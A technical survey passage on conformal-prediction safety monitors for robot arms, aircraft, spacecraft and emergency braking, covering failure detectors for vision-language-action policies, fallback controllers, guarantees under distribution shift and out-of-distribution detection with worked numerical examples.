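The paper's main results use the threshold in the third row, which the theorem does not cover. This threshold is the 1−δ quantile of the calibration scores at each step. Different successful runs can exceed it at different steps, so the false alarm rate over a whole run is far higher than δ.

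More troubling, false alarms exceeded the theorem's bounds in the rows it was meant to cover. The average δ is 0.055, but the conformal band gave false alarms in 16% of successful runs. When either score could raise an alarm, the union bound would allow false alarms in 11% of successful runs, but the tests found them in 82%. Some of the successful test runs took place in altered scenes, to which the theorem does not apply. Römer and colleagues also trained the novelty networks on the calibration runs, which makes the calibration scores too low. They acknowledge that the theorem strictly requires separate runs but found that reusing the same runs worked well.

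Ten calibration runs are also too few. At δ = 0.1, a finite threshold requires at least nine runs to set the height, which would leave one to compute the average. At the other nine values of δ, even all ten runs would not be enough to set the height. The guarantee therefore gives reason to expect few false alarms under ideal conditions, but the measured rates are a better guide to these experiments.

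The usefulness of a monitor that detects 91% of failures but also raises false alarms in 35% of successful runs depends on how often the robot fails. If the robot fails in half of 1,000 runs, the monitor raises 455 correct alarms and 175 false ones. If the robot fails in 10% of them, the monitor raises 91 correct alarms and 315 false ones, so more than three in four alarms are false.

The alarm time also doesn't show how much warning the alarm gives. An alarm at 0.30 leaves 70% of the allowed time, but the robot may already have dropped the block. A useful lead time would run from the alarm to the last moment when the run could still be saved, and someone would have to mark that moment in every failed run.

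### Objects and tasks that the calibration runs lack

A false-alarm guarantee applies to successful runs like those in the calibration set. On a new task, a change in timing alone can break it. If the robot in the four-stage example grasps one stage later than usual, its score reaches 9 after the threshold has fallen to 8, so a successful run triggers an alarm. Missed failures have no guarantee even on familiar tasks, and a score trained on those tasks may not rise when the robot fails in a new way.

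*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for vision-language-action policies, which take a written instruction as well as camera images. It starts from an earlier monitor called SAFE. SAFE trains a small network on successful and failed runs to estimate the risk of failure from the policy's internal activations, then computes a conformal band from successful runs.

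SAFECAST adds altered runs to both the training and the calibration data, so that both include the kinds of change that may occur in operation. The researchers place a plush toy or a marker in the scene, change the background, or have ChatGPT rephrase the instruction, and then run the policy again. Changing the scene and the wording together worked best. With one policy in simulation, this raised the best F1 score, an accuracy measure, from 0.922 for visual changes alone to 0.959.

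The main tests used two policies in simulation and two on a real robot arm. The tests on the real arm included new objects, new tasks, clutter, and different lighting and starting positions. Training used 539 and 706 runs in simulation, but only 76 and 78 on the real arm. F1 combines the share of failures detected with the share of alarms that are correct, and the table shows its average over allowed false-alarm rates from 0.1 to 0.9.

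| Setting | Successful calibration runs (original + altered) | F1 if it always raises an alarm | F1 of SAFE | F1 of SAFECAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, π₀ | 45 + 53 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Simulation, OpenVLA | 42 + 23 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Real arm, π₀ | 14 + 9 | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| Real arm, π₀-FAST | 19 + 12 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

SAFECAST improves on SAFE in every row. But for π₀ on the real arm, a monitor that always raises an alarm gets a higher F1 than either. F1 doesn't count successful runs that pass without an alarm, so constant alarms can score well when failures are common. Their score of 0.73 here implies that about 58% of these runs failed. Average F1 alone can therefore be a poor measure of how useful a monitor is.

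Rajaprakash and colleagues also report the area under a curve of detection rate against false-alarm rate. Random guessing normally scores 0.5. But they compute the area only over the thresholds they tested, and constant alarms score 0. SAFECAST's 0.38 for π₀ on the real arm therefore can't be compared with 0.5 or with areas from other studies. An operator can't use either measure to work out how many false alarms to expect at a chosen setting, or how early the warnings come.

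Calibrating on runs from altered conditions does not restore the guarantee for every change. For π₀ on the real arm, nine of the 23 successful calibration runs come from altered conditions, so the false-alarm limit would apply to operation with the same mix of conditions, assuming the altered runs are representative. Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that performance may still degrade under changes they did not include. Only eight of their calibration runs on the real arm had new objects or tasks, and a separate threshold for such runs would need at least nine successes at δ = 0.1.

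As in the Mountain Car study, the guarantee holds even when the training data differ from the data seen in operation. In one experiment, a risk network trained entirely in simulation and calibrated on real altered runs outperformed one trained and calibrated on the small real data set alone.

### Predicting what the next movement will do

By October 2026, there were enough failure detectors for *REAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) to test eight earlier monitors, including FIPER and two versions of SAFE, against its own, ReAP.

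ReAP trains a network to recognise failures in camera images, using successful and failed runs. No one has to mark when a failure began, because the training target stays at 0 throughout a successful run and rises steadily from 0 to 1 over a failed one. Another network takes the proposed action chunk and predicts how the scene will look to the failure detector after the robot carries it out. The monitor raises an alarm if either the present or the predicted risk exceeds its threshold. Both thresholds come from successful runs not used in training.

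Liu and colleagues publish three averages for each monitor, which are enough to calculate both error rates. The first is the alarm time T, in which a missed failure counts as 1. The second is the time-weighted accuracy A, which is the average of 1 − T and the share of successes without an alarm, so the false-alarm rate is 2 − T − 2A. The third is the balanced accuracy, which is the average of the detection rate and the share of successes without an alarm, so the detection rate can be calculated from it and the false-alarm rate. Each cell below shows the detection rate, then the false-alarm rate.

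| Policy and simulated benchmark | ReAP | FIPER | SAFE (simpler version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 81%, 27% | 69%, 7% | 49%, 12% |
| π₀, LIBERO-10 | 78%, 5% | 85%, 12% | 84%, 11% |
| π₀.₅, RoboTwin | 86%, 29% | 85%, 22% | 55%, 22% |
| Fast-WAM, RoboTwin | 66%, 11% | 52%, 33% | 30%, 18% |

ReAP has the best time-weighted accuracy in all four settings, but it does not always make fewer errors. With OpenVLA, it detects more failures than FIPER but raises four times as many false alarms. Its advantage there is that it raises alarms earlier, at an average time of 0.33 compared with 0.81. For a robot that could injure someone, earlier alarms may well be worth the extra interruptions.

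The results average over five allowed false-alarm rates from 5% to 25%, with a mean of 15%. A conformal band over the whole run would limit the average false-alarm rate to 15% for FIPER and SAFE and, by the union bound, to 30% for ReAP. FIPER and SAFE each exceed 15% in two settings. Liu and colleagues also consider setting thresholds step by step, which gives no such guarantee.

On a real robot, ReAP reached a balanced accuracy of 0.71 for folding cloth, 0.90 for stacking plates and 0.80 for picking up cubes, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. FIPER scored 0.51, 0.76 and 0.80 on the same tasks. ReAP is also faster. Its predictor and the policy together take 81 milliseconds, compared with 67 for the policy alone, while FIPER takes 225 because it samples many action chunks.

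None of these monitors has a limit on missed failures, even though ReAP and SAFECAST train on failed runs. Calibrating on failed runs could provide one. Rajaprakash and colleagues set aside 49 failed runs to calibrate the real π₀ monitor, which is enough for a finite threshold at a miss rate of 2%. The false-alarm rate would then have to be measured instead of set in advance, and with the present scores it would probably be high.

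### Warning a test pilot a quarter of a second ahead

In a flight test, pilots fly aggressive manoeuvres to learn how an aircraft responds. Because they don't yet know exactly how it will behave, they need a warning in time to abort. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (Feldman, Harp and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor that limits missed failures. This is possible because a simulator can produce failures without risk.

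Feldman and colleagues use the example of a rudder doublet, in which the pilot commands the rudder one way for a second, then the other way for another. The simulated aircraft follows linear equations with uncertain coefficients. For each flight, they draw new coefficients from a known range, and they count the flight as unsafe if the sideways acceleration reaches 0.5 g. They simulate flights until 50 are unsafe. If one flight in 100 were unsafe, this would take about 5,000 flights. A computer can easily simulate that many, but it would be impractical to run as many trials on a robot arm.

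The monitor works in four steps:

1. Every 0.05 seconds, take the last three readings. Each has six numbers: sideslip angle, roll rate, yaw rate, sideways acceleration and the two control-surface positions.
2. Predict the readings 0.25 seconds ahead with a linear formula fitted to the safe flights.
3. Compare the prediction with predictions from past flights. The score is the squared distance to the nearest one from an unsafe flight, minus the squared distance to the nearest one from a safe flight.
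4. Raise an alarm if the score is at or below a calibrated threshold.

A low score means danger. If the prediction lies at a squared distance of 4 from the nearest unsafe example and 9 from the nearest safe one, its score is 4 − 9 = −5.

For calibration, Feldman and colleagues take the prediction from 0.25 seconds before each unsafe flight crossed the limit and score it against the other 49 unsafe flights and all the safe ones. With 50 scores and an allowed miss rate of 0.1, the threshold is the 46th smallest score. A new unsafe flight scores above this threshold with probability at most 0.1.

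This uses the same 50 flights as both examples and calibration data, which would break split conformal prediction. It works here because, if the new unsafe flight were added to the 50, each of the 51 could be scored against the other 50, and all 51 scores would be exchangeable. The actual calibration leaves the new flight out. Adding it could only bring the nearest unsafe example closer and lower the calibration scores, so leaving it out makes the threshold higher and the monitor more cautious than necessary.

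Among flights that become unsafe, the probability that the monitor fails to warn at least 0.25 seconds ahead is guaranteed to be at most the chosen rate. This probability is over the aircraft coefficients of both the 50 calibration flights and the new flight. Unlike the F-16 guarantee, this one does not depend on how common unsafe flights are.

Checking at every time step doesn't weaken this guarantee, since an earlier alarm also counts as a warning. It does add false alarms, because a safe flight has to stay above the threshold at all 40 time steps of the two-second manoeuvre to avoid one. The robot-arm monitors are designed to limit false alarms, so repeated checks can weaken their guarantee.

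Feldman and colleagues repeated the calibration with ten sets of 50 unsafe flights and tested on 500 flights. The miss rate stayed below the allowed rate throughout. To assess false alarms, they measured the share of safe flights without an alarm, which they report remained good across the range of allowed miss rates. The monitor performed worse without the prediction step.

One alternative, which predicted the sideways acceleration and used its size as the score, did better than the nearest-neighbour score. The nearest-neighbour score is therefore useful only when the monitor can't compute the safety requirement in flight, for example because it takes a long structural analysis. The experiment didn't test such a requirement.

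A quarter of a second is also about how long a person takes to react to a simple signal, which leaves the aircraft little time to respond. The guarantee covers only the warning, so the abort can still fail. The engineer can calibrate for a longer warning, but the monitor then has to predict further ahead and will probably raise more false alarms.

A 10% miss rate applies across many possible aircraft, each with its own draw of coefficients, and not to repeated flights of one aircraft. In the model, the coefficients determine the whole flight, so if the monitor misses a failure on one aircraft, it will miss it again each time the pilot repeats the manoeuvre. The guarantee also assumes that the real aircraft behaves like a draw from the simulated range.

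### What takes over after an alarm

Liu and colleagues recorded ReAP's alarms without changing what the robot did, so their tests do not show whether the alarms would have prevented any failures. That depends on how the system responds to an alarm. A common arrangement is the Simplex architecture, which *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends for systems with learned controllers. The learned controller normally drives the machine, and a simpler, verified controller takes over when the monitored state shows that continuing would violate the safety conditions. The verified controller only has to keep the machine safe, for example by stopping it.

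The system must switch to its backup controller before it leaves the recoverable region, the set of states from which that controller can guarantee safety. Yang, Islam and colleagues compute this region in *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*. A car at 20 m/s that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 40 m to stop. An alarm 30 m before an obstacle may correctly predict a collision, but by then the car has left the recoverable region. A delay of 0.25 seconds before braking adds 5 m to the stopping distance.

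Recent work tries to make the backup faster or the region larger. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) criticises earlier designs for guaranteeing only that the system recovers eventually, and develops backup controllers that recover in time. *Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026) requires an accurate model only of the recovery behaviour. The learned controller can take any action as long as a certified switch remains available.

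Models of the backup can also be wrong. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), a Simplex system stayed safe in simulation, but the researchers had to add safety margins on the physical robot because their model left out some of its dynamics. With these margins, the robot stayed within the permitted 1 m of its path in three of the runs on one configuration.

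If the backup is imperfect, false alarms are also a safety problem. Suppose a robot fails in 50 of 1,000 runs, the monitor misses 10% of the failures, and the backup itself fails in 2% of takeovers. Five failures go unnoticed, and about one of the 45 takeovers after a correct alarm goes wrong. False alarms in 30% of the 950 good runs cause 285 unnecessary takeovers, of which about six go wrong. The monitor reduces the total from 50 failures to about 12, and about half of these come from false alarms.

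### A deadline for recovery

An immediate takeover can also prevent a controller from recovering on its own. *Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy* (Shojaei, 2026) describes a learned spacecraft controller that works out during flight which actuator is faulty and adapts to the fault. In simulation, it recovered from 97.8% of faults that reversed an actuator's direction and 94.4% of those that changed its strength. But it needs time to adapt, and the spacecraft may look as though it is failing in the meantime. A safety shield that takes over immediately and keeps control would stop the adaptation before it could work.

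Shojaei's remedy is a recovery deadline computed with split conformal prediction. *Conformal Recovery-Deadline Certificates for Runtime Assurance of Adapting Controllers* (2026) combines a statistical deadline, which determines when to fall back, with a verified monitor that provides the hard limit.

The simplest way to calibrate such a deadline is to simulate faults, keep the runs in which the controller recovers, and record how long each recovery takes. With 19 recoveries and δ = 0.1, the deadline is the 18th shortest time. If that is 12 seconds, a controller that is going to recover does so within 12 seconds with probability at least 0.9, so the backup interrupts at most 10% of recoveries. This is a false-alarm guarantee, because calibration uses only successful runs.

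If a controller never recovers, the backup always takes over once the deadline passes. But the 12-second deadline is based on how long recoveries take, not on how long the spacecraft can survive without one. If the spacecraft could begin to tumble beyond recovery after eight seconds, a 12-second deadline would be too late. The verified monitor therefore also forces the takeover when the spacecraft approaches a hard safety limit, even before the deadline.

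In Shojaei's spacecraft system, the shield enforces nine rules written in temporal logic, and a model checker has verified that the predictor behind them is sound. With the recovery deadline, the controller remained 94.5% autonomous, and the shield still caught the cases where the controller did not recover.

The deadline's reliability depends on the range of simulated faults. A retrained controller scored 57–67% on faults beyond its training range, and four times as much data from within that range lowered its score. If recoveries from such faults also take longer, the backup will interrupt more than the allowed share of them. The hard limit still applies as long as the verified model describes the spacecraft correctly.

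## When the size of the shift is bounded in advance: an aircraft and a robot arm

The spacecraft's recovery deadline was only as reliable as the range of faults in the simulator, and every other guarantee so far has a similar weakness. In *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023) address this weakness by setting an upper limit ε on how far the distribution of runs in operation may lie from that of the calibration runs. They make the calibrated bound large enough to hold for the worst distribution within that limit. This technique, robust conformal prediction, comes from a 2020 paper by Cauchois and others. Zhao and colleagues apply it to the direct and indirect monitors from the F-16 study.

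### Measuring the difference between two distributions

Suppose gusty weather is more common in operation than it was during calibration:

| | Calm | Gusty |
|---|---|---|
| Share of calibration flights | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Share of flights in operation | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Ratio (operation to calibration) | 0.875 | 1.5 |

An f-divergence turns such ratios into a single number. It applies a convex function f, with f(1) = 0, to each ratio and averages the results using the calibration shares. For an operating distribution P and a calibration distribution Q, the general formula is

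D_f(P, Q) = ∫ f(dP/dQ) dQ

If the two distributions are identical, every ratio is 1 and the divergence is zero.

Total variation is the f-divergence with f(z) = ½|z − 1|. In the example it is ½ × (0.8 × 0.125 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.1. It is also the largest difference between an event's probabilities under the two distributions. Here a gusty flight has that difference, with probability 0.3 in operation and 0.2 in calibration.

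A limit on the shift in trajectories also applies to the shift in scores. The score is a function of the trajectory, so "the score is above 35 ft" describes a set of trajectories whose probability can change by at most ε. This is a case of the data processing inequality, which holds for every f-divergence.

The shift in the scores can be much smaller than the shift in the trajectories. In one example, Zhao and colleagues take a single simulated F-16 flight and add independent noise to the altitude at every step, with a standard deviation of 3 ft in calibration and 3.5 ft in operation. The total variation distance between the two distributions is only about 0.07 at any one step, but it grows to about 0.74 over all 106 steps. Their estimate for the monitor's scores was at most 0.142, which still allows a guarantee, whereas a limit of 0.74 would be useless in practice.

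### Raising the rank

With total variation, the correction takes only a few steps to derive. If C is the p-th smallest of K calibration scores, a new score from the calibration distribution is at most C with probability at least p/(K+1). In operation, this event can lose at most ε of its probability, so the bound still holds with probability at least p/(K+1) − ε. Keeping this at 1−δ or more requires

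p = ⌈(K+1)(1 − δ + ε)⌉

Zhao and colleagues write the same rule as a quantile of the K scores at level (1 + 1/K)(1 − δ + ε). This is ordinary conformal prediction with δ − ε in place of δ.

In the earlier example with 19 calibration flights and δ = 0.1, a shift of ε = 0.05 raises the rank from 18 to 19. The guaranteed margin then falls from 15 ft to 4 ft. Any larger shift would leave no finite bound, because the rank cannot exceed K. In general, the shift must satisfy

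ε ≤ δ − 1/(K+1)

More calibration runs raise this limit towards δ but never beyond it. A shift with a total variation of ε can replace a share ε of flights with flights of any kind, including crashes. If ε is δ or more, no finite bound can cover 1−δ of flights under every permitted shift.

The limit is especially restrictive for an indirect monitor that splits δ over H future steps, because ε must then be below δ/H. Zhao and colleagues therefore use one scaled score per run. They also present a less cautious version that calibrates the margin of each condition in the specification, which avoids searching a region around each forecast state for the worst case.

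### The F-16 with different starting conditions

Lindemann and colleagues check the correction by starting the F-16's test flights 2 ft lower and 1 ft/s faster on average than the calibration flights, with the same spread. They estimate the total variation distance at 0.129 and set δ = 0.2. With K = 700, the rank rises from ⌈701 × 0.8⌉ = 561 to ⌈701 × 0.929⌉ = 652.

| | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
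| Rank of C among 700 scores | 561 | 652 |
| Lowest possible coverage if ε = 0.129 | 67.1% | 80.1% |
| Direct monitor, 500 repetitions | below 80% | above 80% |
| Indirect monitor, 500 repetitions | reaches 80% | reaches 80% |

The indirect monitor reached 80% without the correction because it was already very conservative, but it is not guaranteed to do so under another shift of the same size.

With 700 calibration flights and δ = 0.05, the value Lindemann and colleagues used for the unshifted flights, the bound is finite only if the shift is at most 0.0486. For a shift of 0.129, the smallest usable δ is just over 0.13, so even a change of 2 ft and 1 ft/s limits the guarantee to about 87%. This is a serious restriction for a safety monitor, because the guarantee limits missed failures only if δ is below the aircraft's failure rate.

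The total variation in this experiment can also be calculated exactly, and is 0.112, because the starting conditions follow known normal distributions. These conditions are the only source of randomness, so the distribution of scores cannot shift by more than that. The estimate of 0.129 was slightly too high, which makes the monitor more cautious than necessary, but its guarantee still holds.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which uses f(z) = z ln z, gives a better result for the same flights. For these starting conditions it equals 0.04. To use it, the engineer needs g(β), the smallest probability that an event can have in operation if its probability in calibration is β. For total variation, g(β) is β − ε, or zero if that is negative. For other divergences, a computer can find it by a simple search. With a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.04, an event needs a probability of about 0.9897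 in calibration to be guaranteed a probability of at least 0.95 in operation. The rank at δ = 0.05 is then ⌈701 × 0.9897⌉ = 694, so the bound is now finite.

If an event almost never happens in calibration, a limit of ε on total variation still allows its probability to rise by as much as ε. A limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence allows a much smaller rise, because the ratio of the event's new probability to its old one would otherwise be enormous. But the engineer has to justify this stronger assumption, and a finite sample contains little information about very rare events.

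### A robot arm and a swarm of drones

Zhao and colleagues' main case study uses a simulated Franka robot arm. The arm picks up a 3 cm box, carries it past a human inspector and places it near a target. Whenever the box is within 0.9 m of the inspector, its speed must be at most 0.6 m/s. Both horizontal coordinates of the box's starting position are drawn uniformly from 0.40 to 0.60 m in calibration and from 0.41 to 0.61 m in operation.

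The starting squares overlap by (0.19/0.20)², or about 90%, so the total variation between starting positions is 0.0975. Zhao and colleagues estimated a total variation of 0.051 from the direct monitor's scores and 0.076 from the indirect monitors' scores. With K = 1,500 and δ = 0.2, these estimates raise the rank from 1,201 to 1,278 for the direct monitor and to 1,315 for the indirect ones.

Both indirect versions held in more than 80% of test runs. For the direct monitor, Zhao and colleagues conclude that the uncorrected bound cannot handle the shift, but they don't report average coverage with or without the correction. If their estimate of ε is right, the uncorrected coverage must have been at least about 75%, so the experiment is a fairly mild test of the correction.

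Total variation gives a valid limit here, but the Kullback–Leibler divergence would not work. Almost 10% of the boxes in operation start in a strip that the calibration runs never reach, so the ratio there is infinite.

*Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to groups of robots. Its specification language adds conditions on space and communication to signal temporal logic. In the case study, a swarm of drones flies among 14 obstacles. One drone must avoid the ground and the obstacles, reach the goal area, and always have a fast enough connection to some drone flying at or below 50 m. Drones at that height can relay messages to an observer on the ground. The swarm's reference speed is 6 in calibration and 5.9 in operation. With K = 500 and δ = 0.2, the uncorrected rank is 401.

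| Drones in the swarm | Estimated ε | Corrected rank |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.140 | 471 |
| 7 | 0.077 | 440 |
| 10 | 0.145 | 474 |

A speed change of less than 2% thus rules out any guarantee at δ = 0.05 in all three swarms. With five drones, the uncorrected direct monitor fell short of 80% coverage. For a simpler specification about one drone in that swarm, the estimated shift was 0.172, and coverage with the correction was centred above 80%.

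The researchers also compared three forecasting networks, using δ = 0.3 and their largest estimated shift, 0.217. In a single experiment with 100 test flights per network, the direct bound held in 78% of flights with an LSTM, 69% with a convolutional network and 87% with a transformer. Chance could easily explain the difference between 69% and the 70% target. The transformer had the highest coverage but the least accurate forecasts, and its lower bounds on the robustness value were the least informative.

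The direct monitor remained practical as the swarm grew, taking 0.05 seconds per check with five drones and 0.09 with ten. The indirect version that searches for the worst state in each region took 3.1 seconds with five drones and 7.8 with ten, which could be too slow during flight.

### Where the limit on the shift comes from

To estimate ε for the robot arm, Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues used 800 runs from calibration conditions and 800 from operation. They smoothed each set of scores into a density curve and took half the area between the two curves. But an engineer with 800 runs from operation could calibrate on them directly, and the ordinary guarantee would then apply without correction.

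This objection is even stronger when real runs are scarce. Nineteen real runs are enough for a finite bound at δ = 0.05, but 20 are too few to show that a shift is small. If the scores from those 20 runs matched the simulator's perfectly, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality would still allow a difference of up to 0.27 at 95% confidence. The guarantee also does not account for the possibility that ε is underestimated.

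Zhao and colleagues reply that they estimated ε only to validate their method. In practice, they treat it as a tuning parameter, like the margins engineers add in robust control to allow for model errors. This removes the need for data from operation, but the guarantee then depends on a value of ε that someone has to justify.

An engineer can sometimes justify the limit on the shift from what is known about the inputs. The F-16's limit of 0.112 and the robot arm's limit of 0.0975 both follow from the starting conditions alone, without any runs from operation. For a real system, records of wind or traffic could be used in the same way. This works only if the system responds to a given input in the same way in calibration and operation, which a simulator does not ensure.

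The correction is also useful for conditions that have not occurred yet. Runs from this summer can calibrate a monitor for the summer, but next winter's runs aren't available yet. If the scores from several past seasons or test sites differ by at most 0.03, an engineer might choose ε = 0.05 for the next one. This choice requires a judgement about future conditions, even if the engineer collects more data now.

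An engineer can also turn the question round and calculate how large a shift an existing certificate would survive. If v of K calibration runs violate the specification, the offline certificate still holds for every shift up to

ε = δ − (v+1)/(K+1)

For 500 cart-pole runs and δ = 0.05, this is 0.048 with no violations and 0.028 with ten. The calculation needs no estimate of the actual shift, and a reviewer can compare the result with the changes expected in operation. This may well be the best use of the method when nobody knows ε.

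### Weighting the calibration runs when only the inputs change

A limit on total variation doesn't account for which runs become more common. In the weather example, ε is 0.1, so at δ = 0.1 no number of calibration flights gives a finite bound after the correction. But if, as before, the uncorrected bound holds in 97.5% of calm flights and 60% of gusty ones, the change in weather lowers its coverage only from 90% to 0.7 × 0.975 + 0.3 × 0.6, or about 86%. The correction allows for a much worse change than this one.

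Weighted conformal prediction uses the known change instead. It assumes covariate shift, meaning that the distribution of inputs changes but the system's behaviour for a given input stays the same. The method weights each calibration run by the probability of its input in operation divided by the probability of that input in calibration. The bound is a quantile of the weighted scores, with the new run's weight placed on an infinite score, as with the "+1" in ordinary conformal prediction.

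Suppose there are 100 calibration flights, 80 calm and 20 gusty. Each calm flight has a weight of 0.875 and each gusty flight 1.5, for a total of 100. If the new flight is gusty, the total becomes 101.5, and at δ = 0.1, flights with a combined weight of up to 10.15 may score above the bound. The new flight's weight counts toward this limit, which leaves 8.65, enough for five gusty calibration flights. If the highest scores all come from gusty flights, the bound is therefore the 95th smallest calibration score, compared with the 91st without weights.

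Weighting makes the calibration set less informative when a few runs carry most of the weight. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is a run's weight, measures this loss. It is about 94 in the example. If 90% of flights in operation were gusty, it would be about 25, because the result would depend mostly on the 20 gusty flights. For the F-16's change in starting conditions, 700 flights would have an effective sample size of about 646, so weighting would lose little information and would allow a guarantee at δ = 0.05. Weighting would fail for the robot arm because no calibration run represents the new strip of starting positions.

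The ratios are often unknown and hard to estimate. *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies classifiers that label trajectories using a learned temporal-logic formula. The method refines the formula with a small set of trajectories from deployment, then estimates weights for calibration. Each estimate compares a trajectory's distance to its neighbours in the training data with its distance to its neighbours in the deployment data. The method raises the ratio of these distances to the power of the number of dimensions, so with ten dimensions a 10% error in the ratio changes the weight by a factor of 2.6. It also limits extreme weights for stability.

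They tested the method on ship trajectories and on a simulated robot that places blocks. After the refinement, weighted and standard calibration gave nearly the same results. This supports refining the formula but is little evidence of how well weighting corrects a shift that remains. Their formula also leaves out the new run's weight, and the other weights are estimates, so the theoretical guarantee holds only approximately.

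*Conformal Inference under High-Dimensional Covariate Shifts via Likelihood-Ratio Regularization*, by Joshi, Kiyani and colleagues, presents a method that learns an input-dependent threshold from labelled calibration data and unlabelled inputs from operation, without estimating the ratios separately. On a data set with 127 input variables, the method's coverage was closer to the target than that of the methods it was compared with. The guarantee includes error terms, one of which remains even with unlimited data if the chosen family of thresholds cannot represent the true ratio well.

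This is another answer to the objection about data from operation, because a drone operator can collect camera images or wind measurements without waiting for full flights with known outcomes. The approach still requires the relation between inputs and scores to stay the same. If a worn motor makes the drone respond differently to the same wind, new wind data won't correct the bound.

### Small differences in every run

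A real machine may differ slightly from its simulator in every run, and total variation can be large even when that difference is small. Suppose a monitor's scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 ft in the simulator, and every score is 5 ft higher on the real aircraft. The total variation is about 0.20, so a guarantee based on total variation is impossible at δ = 0.1, even though adding 5 ft to the bound would restore its coverage.

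Aolaritei, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, describe a shift with two numbers. One limits how far an ordinary value may move, and the other limits the share of values that may change by any amount. If a score may rise by up to a and an additional share r may change arbitrarily, the corrected bound is

the score at rank ⌈(K+1)(1 − δ + r)⌉, plus a

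When a = 0, this reduces to the total-variation rule. In the example, a = 5 ft and r = 0. Aolaritei and colleagues show that a shift of this kind in complex data produces the same kind of shift in the scores, where the worst-case quantile and coverage can be calculated exactly. A limit on the change in the state can therefore be converted into a limit on the change in the score. For "always stay above 100 ft", an altitude error of at most 5 ft at every step changes the robustness value by at most 5 ft.

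The engineer still needs to measure the gap, for example by starting the real machine and the simulator under the same conditions and recording how far the real score exceeds the simulated one. Suppose the largest excess in 19 such pairs is 6 ft. By the usual rank argument, the excess in a new pair is at most 6 ft with probability at least 0.95. If the simulator alone gives a bound of 35 ft at δ = 0.01, the union bound gives 41 ft for the real machine at δ = 0.06.

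Calibrating directly on the 19 real runs would give a bound at δ = 0.05 without any simulator, so pairing adds little for a single specification. Pairing becomes more useful if the engineer records the largest difference between the real and simulated states, because one set of real runs can then support bounds for many specifications under the same controller and operating conditions. The F-16, Franka and drone experiments do not test this step, because their calibration and test runs both come from a simulator.

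## Detecting during operation that the calibration no longer applies: driving and robot perception

An engineer has to choose a limit on the shift, or a set of weights, from what is known about operating conditions. If conditions change unexpectedly, the calibrated bound can fail unnoticed. A detector can warn of such a change by comparing incoming data with the calibration data.

### An emergency brake in the rain

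In *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Cai and Koutsoukos (2020) built such a detector for an emergency brake in the CARLA simulator. A car approaches a stopped car at 90 to 100 km/h from about 100 m away. A neural network estimates the distance from camera images, and a learned controller brakes so that the car stops 1 to 3 m short.

The training images had a rain setting between 0 and 20, on a scale that goes up to 100. The distance estimate was off by about 0.56 m on average on such images. In one run with heavier rain, the error reached almost 11 m and the car crashed. The simulated rain affects only the images, not the brakes.

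The detector uses a network that has learned what normal images look like. In one version, an autoencoder compresses each image and reconstructs it, and the nonconformity score is the squared difference between the two. In the other, a network maps normal images close to a fixed point, and the score is the squared distance from that point. The detector then ranks each new score among those of 2,040 calibration images. This rank gives a conformal p-value:

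p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as large as the new one) / (K + 1)

If three of 99 calibration scores are at least as large as the new score, p is 4/100, or 0.04. When nothing has changed, a p-value of 0.04 or less occurs at most 4% of the time. Without ties, p is at most δ exactly when the new score exceeds the calibrated bound C.

Conformal anomaly detection raises an alarm whenever the p-value falls below a chosen level. Boursinos and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Assurance Monitoring of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, apply the same idea to classifiers, such as those that recognize traffic signs. They compute a p-value for every possible label and raise an alarm unless exactly one label is plausible.

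With 20 images per second and a significance level of 0.01, a detector that judges each image separately would raise about 12 false alarms a minute. Cai and Koutsoukos therefore combine several p-values into a statistic that grows when many of them are small. The autoencoder version of their method combines p-values from several variations of one image, and the distance version combines those from recent images. They tested the method on 108 runs with normal rain and 92 in which the rain became heavier than in training.

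| Score | P-values combined | False alarms | Missed changes | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 10 | 0 of 108 | 0 of 92 | 0.93 s |
| Autoencoder | 20 | 2 of 108 | 0 of 92 | 0.88 s |
| Distance from a point | 10 | 1 of 108 | 0 of 92 | 0.72 s |
| Distance from a point | 20 | 0 of 108 | 0 of 92 | 0.66 s |

At 95 km/h, a car travels about 17 m in 0.66 seconds. Cai and Koutsoukos set the alarm thresholds by trial, so the false-alarm figures are measurements without a guarantee. Even if they set the thresholds on separate runs, zero false alarms in 108 runs would still be compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 2.7% of runs, at 95% confidence.

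### A bet against exchangeability

The statistic comes from the conformal test martingale, which can provide a guarantee. The martingale works like the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets, before each new p-value, that it will be small. If the data are exchangeable, and each new score is ranked among all earlier ones with ties broken at random, the p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The gambler's expected wealth after the next bet then equals their present wealth, which is the defining property of a martingale.

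One suitable bet multiplies the wealth by 0.5/√p. The average of this factor over all p between 0 and 1 is exactly 1, so the bet is fair. The gambler gains when p is below 0.25 and loses when it is above. In this example, the conditions change after the third input:

| Input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p-value | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
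| Factor | 0.625 | 1.25 | 1 | 2.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Wealth | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 1.95 | 9.77 | 24.4 | 122 |

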